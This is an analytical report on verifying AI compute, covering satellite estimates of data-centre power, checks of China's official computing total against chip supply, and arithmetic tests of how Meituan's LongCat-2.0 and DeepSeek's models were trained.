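The best test of the method is a site whose true capacity is public. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, on a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 megawatts. The estimate was also nearly perfect in the one other case where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity.

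For other sites, Epoch AI compared the model's predictions with less direct evidence, such as a reported number of chips. The predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. The largest error was higher at first, and Epoch AI then adjusted the model, partly to fit the same data. The results are therefore weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than they seem, since a model should do well on data used to tune it.

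When several sources of evidence exist for a site, the analyst does not have to rely on the cooling model. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. American sites are easier to assess this way because local governments often publish permits that list generators and turbines, documents that few rivals would supply.

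The method can also expose an exaggeration. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, but an image published by Epoch AI's researchers suggested that the site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, as 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported. The gap was too large for a typical modelling error to explain. Epoch AI now puts the site at 946 megawatts, close to what Musk claimed. He was describing capacity he would soon have, and a government that announces a large computing total might do the same.

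The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images with announcements in two cases. The first was a 100-megawatt data centre that the company Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 Khazna said it had broken ground, and an image from the day before the announcement confirmed this. In April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and in August the steel was still nearing completion. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". However, the company had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

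The second case was Colossus, the older sister site of Colossus 2. The local utility had said that one substation would supply 150 megawatts. Another substation looked about the same size in the images, so it would probably supply about 150 megawatts too. That estimate matched the utility's announcement. The cooling method was less precise, giving a range of 200 to 500 megawatts against a published figure of 300. A range that wide would be of little use for checking whether the site had grown by a third.

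Images also helped enforce a limit at Colossus. Its owner had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 in April 2025. The company began removing some after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Counting large outdoor machines against an agreed maximum is much easier than estimating the number of chips indoors.

The federation's study is not fully independent of Epoch AI, because its author had worked on Epoch AI's database. None of the sites in these examples is in China, where designs may differ. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus planned for 800 megawatts that has no central chillers. Some buildings are hard to assess even in the United States. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, but a single data centre can hold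 tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

### Heat and electricity use

Cooling equipment shows how much power a site could use. Actual use is usually lower. Epoch AI estimates that it averages 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. For Horinger's 170 megawatts, that would be roughly 100 to 135 megawatts.

Infrared images could give a more direct reading, because they record heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings that stay at a steady temperature all day, as a data centre might if its chips run constantly. In principle, a heat measurement could even replace the published occupancy figure for Horinger, since empty racks give off no heat. Infrared images from orbit have recently become more detailed. SatVu's HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, enough to distinguish one building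 from the next. The Federation of American Scientists recommends trying such images on data centres but has not yet done so. Epoch AI sometimes uses infrared video from drones, but a rival state could keep drones out of its airspace.

Electricity records would also be useful, because a busy data centre draws power around the clock, while most customers use less at night. But Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency miners do too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some with capacities of up to 500 megawatts. The utility also owns the records, so a foreign analyst would need its cooperation or would have to obtain them by spying.

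### Finding a site that nobody has declared

Analysts already had some reason to examine all the sites described so far. Finding a secret site is harder. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even very large data centres from images without knowing roughly where to look, because the buildings can be too generic. Cloud can block the view for long periods, and new high-resolution images cost hundreds to thousands of dollars each.

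Epoch AI's database gives some idea of how much computing power can go unmapped even when nobody is hiding it. In November 2025 it covered an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026 it included 96 sites and covered about 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI calculates this share by comparing the computing power at the sites it has mapped with its estimate of all the chips sold. The remainder is a poor measure of secrecy, because much of it is probably in sites that are smaller than 100 megawatts or that the researchers have not yet examined.

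Koopmanschap and Barten tried to find the size below which data centres escape detection. They rely on one small study, in which Joshua Clymer built a computer program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100e, and missed all four of the smaller ones. Cooling may explain this threshold. A 10-megawatt site fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs a large array of cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A 1-megawatt site can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a 0.1-megawatt site fits into a 12-metre container.

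A search of a whole country would also produce false alarms. If 3% of a million smaller commercial buildings had cooling towers, an analyst would have 30,000 to rule out, although most would have fewer or smaller towers than an AI site.

Ordinary data centres are a more serious source of confusion, because they have the same generators, substations and cooling equipment. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, satellites are unlikely to be able to tell AI data centres from others. The north zone at Horinger suggests that this is too pessimistic when the difference in cooling is large, but a modest AI cluster inside a big ordinary data centre might add little that is visible in an image. China has many such buildings. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, track more than 1,000 data centres there with a total capacity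 of over 24 gigawatts. They note that published estimates of the national total differ by a factor of 15, though they also sell the data meant to resolve the disagreement. Tan and colleagues report, from a local source, that a single industrial zone near Ulanqab had 22 data centre projects under construction in 2026.

Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that deliberately hides a site could keep even 10,000 to 100,000 H100e from being detected, although hiding the larger amount would be difficult. They don't give a probability, partly because so much depends on what intelligence agencies can do. Instead, they use chip ownership to set a rough upper limit. About 78% of the world's AI chips can be traced to a company, and more research could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. This limit is loose because knowing who bought a chip does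 not reveal which building it is in, and a government could use chips that a known company had bought.

A hidden site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about three days and 10^25 in a month, but would need almost eight years for 10^27, assuming 40% utilisation and a 16-bit speed of about 10^15 operations per second for each H100. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposed agreements that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Satellites might therefore help to enforce the loosest of these limits but not the strictest.

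Combining methods should improve the chance of finding a hidden data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests looking at the suppliers of the other specialised equipment that data centres need, and sending inspectors to sites that look suspicious in satellite images. But the methods tend to miss the same sites, because a small data centre uses less power, needs less equipment and employs fewer people who might reveal it.

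### Training spread over several sites

A developer that could train one model across many small sites would not need a large site. The main obstacle is that chips at different sites must keep exchanging updates to the model. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and each takes up two bytes. Sending a full update between two sites over a link of 400 gigabits per second would take 40 seconds. If the sites did this after every 10 seconds of calculation, the chips would be idle 80% of the time. Exchanging updates only after every 1,000 seconds of calculation would cut the idle time to about 4%, though each calculation might improve the model less.

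Distance adds little to the time data centres take to exchange data, since light travels 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre in about 10 milliseconds. Methods that need less communication, which Koopmanschap and Barten call low-bandwidth training, would therefore make it more practical to spread training across sites, even if the links stayed the same.

China has built a network that might support such training. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports that in December 2025 China activated a system connecting 40 cities over about 2,000 kilometres, which supposedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. This is weak evidence, because Introl is a vendor repeating a claim made for the network, and the 98% figure means little without the size of the model and how often the sites exchanged updates. The report does not show that anyone has trained a leading model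 this way.

Spreading a secret project across more sites would also not make it invisible. If dividing 100,000 H100e among 100 sites instead of ten cut the chance of finding each site from 20% to 5%, the chance that all of them would stay hidden would still fall from about 11% to 0.6%. More sites would help the state hide the project only if the risk at each one fell faster than the number of sites rose, which is possible if sites below 10 megawatts really are almost undetectable. But an outsider who found one small site would still not know how many other sites were being used for the same model.

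Satellite images cannot show whether two declared sites are working on the same training run. Horinger has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, but Horinger and the Ulanqab site together have 18%, so comparing the largest single site in each country could understate what China can train. Spreading chips over more buildings does not change how many chips there are, which is one argument for tracking the chips instead.

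## Testing China's official figure for its AI computing power

China's government publishes a total for the country's AI computing power but does not say which chips or data centres make it up. ChinaTalk did not use this total when it estimated how many chips China had imported, smuggled and made, so its estimate is a fair test of the official figure.

### The official series

Two bodies publish the total, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the National Data Administration:

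| Date | Exaflops | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 788 | Ministry |
| End of September 2025 | about 1,050 | Implied by the ministry's later growth rate |
| End of December 2025 | 1,590 | Data administration |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | Ministry |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | Ministry |
| End of September 2026 | 2,592 | Ministry |

Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) gives the first figure, and CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the December one. These reports include no ministry figure for September 2025, but 周 and 赵 give growth of 146% over the following year, which implies a figure of about 1,050 for that month.

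The two bodies do not always agree. CCTV News reported a ministry total of 2,185 exaflops for the end of June 2026, while the head of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2,400 for the same date, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The data administration had used the higher number in July. The 10% gap suggests that the two bodies count different things, even if both are honest.

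Figures from before 2025 do not belong in the series. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cites a ministry figure of 90 exaflops for the end of 2024, but Digital China Summit (2025) cites 748 for the first quarter of 2025. China could not have installed that much in three months. Its reported total for all kinds of computing rose about as steeply, from 280 exaflops to roughly 2,100, so the ministry had probably begun to count at a lower precision, at which chips can do more operations per second. Gu reported that the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur put China's AI computing power in 2024 at 725 exaflops, which fits the newer measure.

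### "6,000 times higher"

When the ministry announced its figure of 1,882 exaflops, some press coverage treated it as a sign of hidden capacity. *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, a South China Morning Post story carried by The Star, compared the figure with China's entries in the Top500 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The 6,000-fold ratio implies that those entries total about 0.3 exaflops.

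Part of the difference arises because the Top500 test uses 64-bit numbers, which most AI chips process much more slowly than 16-bit ones. The article acknowledged that the two figures were not directly comparable, and estimated that 1,882 exaflops would be equivalent to between 120 and 230 by the Top500 standard. That is still roughly 400 to 700 times the Chinese total on the list.

The rest is mostly due to what the list covers. It ranks only 500 machines, their owners choose whether to enter them, and few companies enter their AI data centres. Jack Dongarra, one of the list's founders, said in 2023 that China had stopped submitting its most advanced machines.

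A publicly known American example gives a similarly large ratio. SpaceX's Colossus 2, at 1.11 million H100e, has a 16-bit rating of about 1,100 exaflops, around 600 times the score of El Capitan, the fastest machine on the list that the article used.

### From exaflops to chips

The ministry's figure for March is a 16-bit one, and Xinhua labels the December figure the same way. Epoch AI puts the H100's 16-bit speed at 989 teraflops, or about 0.99 petaflops (a petaflops is a thousandth of an exaflops). The conversion is therefore:

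1,882 exaflops ÷ 0.989 petaflops per H100 ≈ 1.9 million H100e

ChinaTalk's counts of legal imports (460,000), smuggled chips (452,000) and domestic chips (904,000) add up to about 1.8 million H100e, 5% less than the official figure. Neither ChinaTalk nor the ministry made this comparison, which is calculated from their published numbers.

ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Those chips do not belong in this comparison because the ministry's figure is for computing facilities in China.

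The match is closer than the quality of the data justifies. ChinaTalk published its count in April 2026, but much of the underlying data stops in 2025. ChinaTalk's count is 13% above the official figure for the end of 2025, which converts to 1.6 million H100e, rather than 5% below.

The components are also very uncertain, especially the smuggled chips, for which ChinaTalk's 90% range is about 190,000 to 1.3 million H100e. If the components' errors are independent, the range for their sum is roughly 1.4 to 2.7 million H100e. Any official figure between about 1,400 and 2,700 exaflops would therefore have passed this test. A claim of 500 or 5,000 exaflops would have failed, so the comparison is good evidence against a gross exaggeration but little evidence against a modest one.

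### What the ministry might have counted

The official figure might not represent 1.9 million H100e of working chips. Chipmakers often advertise a "sparse" speed, which is up to twice the ordinary "dense" speed. A chip reaches the sparse speed only when the zeros in a model follow a pattern that lets the chip skip them. If companies copied sparse speeds from data sheets into their returns, the total would be too high.

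The ministry might also have included older chips that ChinaTalk ignored, or capacity that was planned or built but not yet fitted with chips. The effects differ a lot in size:

| What the 1,882 exaflops might include | Comparable chips actually installed (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Dense speeds, everything installed | 1.9 million |
| A million old Nvidia V100s | 1.8 million |
| Space for chips in racks that are still empty | 1.4 million |
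| Sparse speeds for foreign chips only | 1.3 million |
| Sparse speeds for all chips | 950,000 |

Old chips contribute least to the total. Nvidia's V100, launched in 2017, is rated at about 125 teraflops for 16-bit calculations, so even a million of them would add only 125 exaflops.

The third row assumes that the ministry counted the data centres' full capacity, and that the chips filled only 71.4% of the racks, the share the ministry gave for computing facilities in June 2026. This is an illustration, since nothing in the announcements suggests that the ministry counted this way.

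In the fourth row, half of the computing power comes from foreign chips, as in ChinaTalk's count, so the official figure would be 1.5 times the true one. This seems a more realistic worry than the last row, because Nvidia publishes sparse speeds for most of its recent AI chips, while a Chinese chip may have no sparse rating to copy.

Only the last row is far outside the range of 1.4 to 2.7 million, but a combination of smaller errors could also put the figure outside it. For example, if companies had used sparse speeds for foreign chips and the ministry had also counted empty racks, the installed total would be about 900,000 H100e.

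Other errors would make the official figure too low. A company might not tell the ministry about smuggled chips, and the military might not report its chips at all. If the official figure left out every smuggled chip, the right comparison would be with ChinaTalk's other two components, which total about 1.4 million H100e. The official figure would then be 40% higher than that total, which would be a reason to suspect that it overstates something else.

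### Does the growth fit the supply?

Checking the growth in China's official figure is a harder test than checking the total. Errors from several years and several sources of chips may cancel out in the total, but growth over six months should roughly match the chips China could have obtained in about that time.

The official figure doubled in the second half of 2025, an increase of about 800 exaflops that would have required around 810,000 H100e. According to IDC data reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*, Chinese makers shipped 1.65 million AI accelerators in all of 2025. If these were as powerful on average as the Chinese chips in ChinaTalk's count, they totaled about 610,000 H100e. Perhaps 60% of that arrived in the second half, judging by the growth in Huawei's shipments. Adding half of the year's smuggled chips, as estimated by ChinaTalk or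 Epoch AI, gives a second-half supply of 520,000 to 610,000 H100e. That leaves a quarter to a third of the reported growth unexplained.

Some of the gap may come from mixing two official series, since the June figure came from the ministry and the December figure from the data administration. If the administration's figure was already 10% higher than the ministry's in December, growth by the ministry's count was only about 670,000 H100e. However, the two bodies' figures were almost the same in mid-2025, so it is unclear when they diverged.

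Late installation could explain more of the gap. Nvidia sold H20s to China until April 2025, and some buyers may not have switched theirs on until the autumn. The government also surveyed the country's computing power in 2025, and any existing data centres it counted for the first time would have looked like growth. Exaggeration would produce the same gap, and the published data are not enough to distinguish it from these innocent explanations.

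Reported growth is closer to estimated supply in the first half of 2026. It was between 600,000 and 820,000 H100e, depending on which body's June figure is right. According to an IDC report described in ifeng's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in those six months. These are equivalent to 290,000 to 440,000 H100e, depending on the mix of 910Cs and the weaker 950PR. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI computing power, so all Chinese makers would have supplied 360,000 to 550,000 H100e. If smuggling continued at its 2025 rate, the total would be 520,000 to 790,000.

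Legal H200 imports could hardly have affected this, since ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries only in August. Each company received about 10,000 chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

Surprisingly, then, IDC also counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. IDC did not say which models they were. If they were all as weak as the H20, they would add only about 100,000 H100e. If they were all B200s, they would add 1.7 million H100e, at least twice the growth that either official body reported.

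To account for the official growth that domestic supply doesn't cover, those Nvidia chips would have to average between about 0.1 and 0.7 H100e each. So if both IDC and the Chinese government are right, either most of those chips were much weaker than an H100 or many were not yet in the official count.

Epoch AI's forecast of 880,000 H100e from Huawei in 2026 provides another check. It implies about 1.1 million from all Chinese makers that year. Adding three-quarters of that to nine months of smuggling at the 2025 rate and the 20,000 H200s gives 1.1 to 1.2 million by the end of September. The official figures show growth of about 1 million, which is reassuringly close. However, Huawei was due to make its strongest new chip only late in the year, so less than three-quarters of the annual supply may have arrived by the end of September.

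Analysts also disagree about the supply. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese makers will ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, 136% more than in 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, just over half of IDC's 1.65 million. The difference could come from what counts as "high-end", but it is larger than the unexplained growth in the official figure.

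China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the ministry now has coordinated monitoring of computing power across the country. Better monitoring should make the total more accurate, but it could also produce another jump as the ministry finds data centres that were already running.

### Estimating from demand

ChinaTalk also tried to estimate how many chips China has from how much they are used. Its second article adds up uses such as chatbots, business software, video generation and recommendation algorithms, and estimates that inference takes 237,000 H100e running around the clock. The estimate for business use, the largest category, relies on a guess that Chinese companies use AI about 40% as much as American ones. The author was least confident about the estimate of 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial uses.

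Chips that serve users are idle some of the time, for example at night. ChinaTalk assumes they are busy 55% of the time, so the work would need about 431,000 H100e.

For training, it starts with the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raises this by half, because it suspects Chinese developers of understating their compute. It then estimates the needs of about 20 developers and adds other work, such as training video models. The total is 298 million H100e-hours a year. If each training chip provides 2,336 hours a year, which is about four months at 80% utilisation, that takes 128,000 H100e. The minimum number of chips is then:

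237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 558,000 H100e

This is far below any count of the chips China has. ChinaTalk bridges the difference with fleet utilisation, the share of all chips that are working at a given moment. This is lower than the utilisation of chips already in service, because the fleet includes chips that are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. The assumed rate largely determines the result:

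| Fleet utilisation | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million |

ChinaTalk says one percentage point changes the total by roughly 186,000 H100e, but that is an average over the whole range. Going from 10% to 11% lowers the total by about 500,000 H100e, while going from 20% to 21% lowers it by about 130,000.

Little evidence supports choosing 20%. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, wrote in November 2025 that the use of AI computing centres varied widely, especially among those led by local governments. This makes a low rate believable for some centres but does not give a national average.

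The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 H100e already include chips that are idle at night or between training runs, yet ChinaTalk divides them by 20%, the share of chips working at a given moment. The average workload is about 237,000 H100e for inference and 34,000 for training. Dividing that total by 20% gives about 1.4 million H100e, half of ChinaTalk's answer.

The rate is also unlikely to stay fixed. ChinaTalk calculates that if inference grew fivefold during 2026, China's fleet would have to reach about 11 million H100e by the end of the year, compared with the 2.6 million implied by the official figure for September. Companies facing such a shortage would presumably use their existing chips more intensively before turning customers away.

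ChinaTalk's central estimate of 2.8 million matches its supply-side total, but the match is weak evidence for either figure. The estimate's range, 1.9 to 5.6 million, would overlap with almost any plausible count. The supply-side total also includes the chips rented abroad, and a company paying for those has good reason to keep more than 20% of them in use.

The match is even weaker support for the ministry's figure, which covers only chips in China. ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million rented H100e is nearly twice the 558,000 it gives as the minimum Chinese companies need. On those numbers, the companies could in principle do all their work on rented chips, so the demand estimate is very little evidence of how many chips are in China.

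## Testing claims about how particular models were trained

Developers that describe how they trained a model often publish its size and the amount of text it learned from. An outsider can use those two numbers to estimate how much computation the training took, then check whether the chips the developer names could have done it in the time available. This method works well for exposing impossible claims, but much less well for identifying which chips a developer used.

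### From a model's size to chip-days

The usual rule of thumb is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model reads and writes. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the active ones are those the model uses for a given token. Some models use all their parameters for every token, but many recent ones are mixtures of experts, which contain many smaller networks and send each token through only a few.

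The six in the rule is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. To process a token, the model multiplies each active parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. The rule tends to underestimate the total because it ignores some of the work, such as comparing each token with earlier ones in the text. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) used the rule to test several Chinese claims and treated the results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

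The next step turns FLOP into chip-days, where one chip-day is one chip running for one day:

chip-days = training FLOP ÷ (rated speed × utilisation × productive time × 86,400)

Utilisation here covers only periods when training is running. Productive time is the share of calendar time in which training progresses, excluding failures and restarts. The last number is the number of seconds in a day.

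### Meituan's 50,000 chips

On 30 June 2026 the Chinese food delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, which it said it had trained entirely on Chinese hardware. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* reported that the cluster had more than 50,000 chips. A year earlier, Blablová and Rahman (2025) had found in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Huawei's publicly disclosed training runs on its own chips used only several thousand.

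The model's information page, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, gives 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active for each token, and more than 35 trillion training tokens. The rule gives:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

An analyst who used all 1.6 trillion parameters by mistake would get a number 33 times as large.

Cunningham assumed that the chips were Huawei's Ascend 910B, which Blablová and Rahman list at 376 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Cunningham used a utilisation rate of 30%, which Huawei had reported for a well-tuned run on about 6,000 Ascends. The result was about 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips.

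That answer implies productive time of about 60%. Cunningham considered anything from 40% to 75% possible, which would mean a run of roughly 52 to 28 days. Utilisation could also have been lower than 30%, because 50,000 chips are harder to synchronise than 6,000. At 20% utilisation and 60% productive time, the run would also take about 52 days.

Meituan's other statements fit this fairly well. *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (数智前线, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, quotes the company as saying that the first and largest stage of training took a little over a month. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) reports that the cluster processed more than a trillion tokens a day when running steadily. At exactly a trillion a day, 35 trillion tokens would take 35 days.

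The daily figure can also be used to check the utilisation. A trillion tokens a day on 50,000 chips is about 67 teraflops per chip, or 18% of the 910B's rating. At 30% utilisation, the same chips would have processed about 1.7 trillion tokens a day while running. Either Meituan's "more than a trillion" meant well over a trillion, or its utilisation was below 30%. Meituan also said that it had improved utilisation 1.5 times and cut daily failures by more than 70%, but without starting points these numbers can't help check the utilisation.

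The arithmetic did reveal one apparent mistake. Meituan's information page of 30 June gave the training as "millions of accelerator-hours", and a later version changed this to "millions of accelerator-days". If the true figure had been 5 million hours, each chip would have had to deliver 560 teraflops, about one and a half times the 910B's maximum. Even at 9 million hours, each chip would have had to average 83% of its maximum throughout training, far above what anyone has reported for Ascends at this scale. The first version was probably a slip, but a false claim of the same size would have been just as easy to spot.

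China also had enough 910Bs. ChinaTalk's count of the country's AI chips includes about 600,000 of them, and Meituan would have needed only about 8%.

### Which chips were they?

Meituan did not name its chip supplier. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, reported that the company had used Huawei's software for communication between chips, which suggests the chips were Huawei Ascends. 数智前线 states that they were Ascends but does not name a source.

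Meituan also said that each of its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes, and that memory was the main bottleneck. Cunningham therefore ruled out Huawei's newer 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and its 950 series, which has 112 to 144. The 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, fits Meituan's description.

The case against Meituan having used Huawei's 910C is weaker than it looks. A 910C contains two dies, with 64 gigabytes of memory per die. If Meituan counted each die as a chip, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang did with Blackwells in 2025, its 50,000 "chips" could have been 25,000 910Cs. Meituan also grouped its chips into units of up to 48 machines, which would fit the 910C too. Import AI (2025) describes a Huawei system that joins 384 910Cs, in 48 machines with eight chips each.

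This doesn't change the estimate of 33 days, because half a 910C has the same rated speed as a 910B. But it matters to a supply-chain analyst, who would be looking for either 50,000 chips or 25,000. The "domestic" chips may also be only partly domestic, since many Ascends contain dies from TSMC.

### Feasible is not the same as true

These calculations show that Meituan could have trained LongCat-2.0 as it says and that its numbers are broadly consistent with one another, but they do not show that it did so. About 10,000 H800s at 40% utilisation could have done the same work in a month. A company that had secretly used them could have published the same parameter and token counts, so those counts do little to show which account is true.

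Other evidence gives Meituan's account some support. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes an earlier Meituan model with about 27 billion active parameters, which the company trained on more than 20 trillion tokens within 30 days. Training that model took about a third of the computing that LongCat-2.0 needed, so the new run would be a large but believable increase. Meituan also described detailed work to make Huawei's software reliable, such as rewriting basic operations to give identical results every time. Meituan could have invented these details, but other Ascend users might notice if they were wrong.

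The model's design is weaker evidence. Cunningham argues that Meituan designed the model around the limits of Chinese chips, partly by adding a 135-billion-parameter block that replaces some calculation with stored patterns. But a developer whose main problem was too little memory would have had reason to avoid such a block. Cunningham also mentions a method for reading long texts selectively, but it is adapted from one by DeepSeek, which has mostly trained on Nvidia chips.

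Meituan has published the model's weights, the final values of its parameters. The weights may contain better evidence about the hardware than the company's description does, as a recent analysis of DeepSeek's weights suggests.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million

In December 2024, DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model said that training had taken 2.788 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which are Nvidia AI chips, or graphics processing units (GPUs). At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Many people took the figure as proof that a leading model could be very cheap to train. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes accusations that DeepSeek's results were propaganda.

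The same check works for V3. Dividing the chip-hours by 2,048 chips gives 57 days. According to the technical report, V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each H800 must then have delivered about 327 teraflops. That is 33% of its 16-bit rating and 17% of its 8-bit rating, both of which are ordinary. The 8-bit rating, which is twice as high, is relevant because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

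If DeepSeek had claimed a fifth as many chip-hours, each chip would have needed to run at 83% of its rated 8-bit speed for the whole period, and the claim would not have been credible. A moderate understatement is harder to detect. ChinaTalk allows for one by raising DeepSeek's chip-hours by half, which lowers the 16-bit utilisation from 33% to 22%, a mediocre but possible rate.

Outsiders can check some of the inputs better than others. DeepSeek released V3's weights, so anyone can count the active parameters, but outsiders have to rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the number of training tokens. If the company had used twice as many tokens, training would have taken about twice as many GPU-hours at the same utilisation.

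The calculation also can't be used to tell whether DeepSeek trained on H800s or banned H100s, because the two chips have the same arithmetic speed. DeepSeek would have had good reason to hide any H100s. CSIS cites better evidence from the analyst Ben Thompson, who points out that many of V3's technical innovations compensate for the H800's slower connections to other chips. A developer with plenty of H100s would have had much less reason to do that work.

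### One run and a whole programme

The $5.6 million is an estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for V3's final training run. DeepSeek's report said the figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and gives little indication of what the company spent on buying chips. CSIS quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks the computing used for a final run is useful for judging efficiency but a very poor guide to the real cost of a project.

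Cunningham suggests that a final run may account for a fifth or less of all the computing that goes into a model. If V3's final run was a fifth of the total, the whole project took about 14 million GPU-hours, worth $28 million at the same hourly price.

Estimates of DeepSeek's total computing hardware are far higher. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips: at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. It also counted 10,000 older A100s and put total spending on servers at $1.63 billion. That is about 290 times $5.6 million, but the two figures are compatible because $5.6 million is the price of using 2,048 chips for two months, while $1.63 billion is the price of buying a large fleet that can serve many projects for years.

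The size of the fleet remains in dispute. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis estimated a similar number of chips, but most of them were the much slower H20s, so its estimate is equivalent to only about 24,500 H100s, not counting the A100s. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

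Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek had used H100s for R1, a model it built on V3. DeepSeek later said in a paper in *Nature* that it had trained R1 on H800s. As with V3, this could be true even if DeepSeek also owned H100s and used them for something else.

At least part of the larger fleet is well established. CSIS cites a Financial Times report that High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, when it could still buy them legally. DeepSeek therefore had access to far more hardware than a casual reader would infer from its $5.6 million figure, even if the V3 report was entirely accurate.

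### What DeepSeek used for V4

The argument over DeepSeek's next major model, V4, is mostly about which chips DeepSeek used at which stage. Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, comes first and normally takes the most computing. Post-training then improves the model's behaviour, for example by having it attempt many problems and rewarding good answers. Inference, which means running the trained model, comes after that.

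Much of the apparent contradiction between public statements about V4 disappears when they are sorted by stage:

| Who | What they said | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | It had optimised V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips | No claim about training |
| Huawei, April 2026 | Its Ascend 950 systems would support V4 | Inference |
| Huawei, according to Reuters | Ascends did some of V4's training | Training, stage not given |
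| DeepSeek's founder, in a leaked transcript | DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips | Not tied to V4's pre-training |
| US official, February 2026 | DeepSeek had trained its newest model on banned Blackwells | Training, stage not given |

The official spoke two months before V4 came out, but was presumably referring to it. Shen reports that V4-Pro, the larger version, used Chinese chips only for inference. 数智前线 cites media reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia hardware and adapted it to Ascends for inference. These accounts conflict with Huawei's if Huawei meant that Ascends did any part of the training, but Huawei's account would be true even if they had done only a little post-training.

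The transcript comes from a July 2026 meeting at which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions for about four hours. According to Cunningham, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek then paused its next fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated that the discussion had become public. This suggests that the meeting was real, but the circulating text may still contain inaccuracies. Liang was also trying to raise money, so he had a reason to make DeepSeek's chip supply sound adequate.

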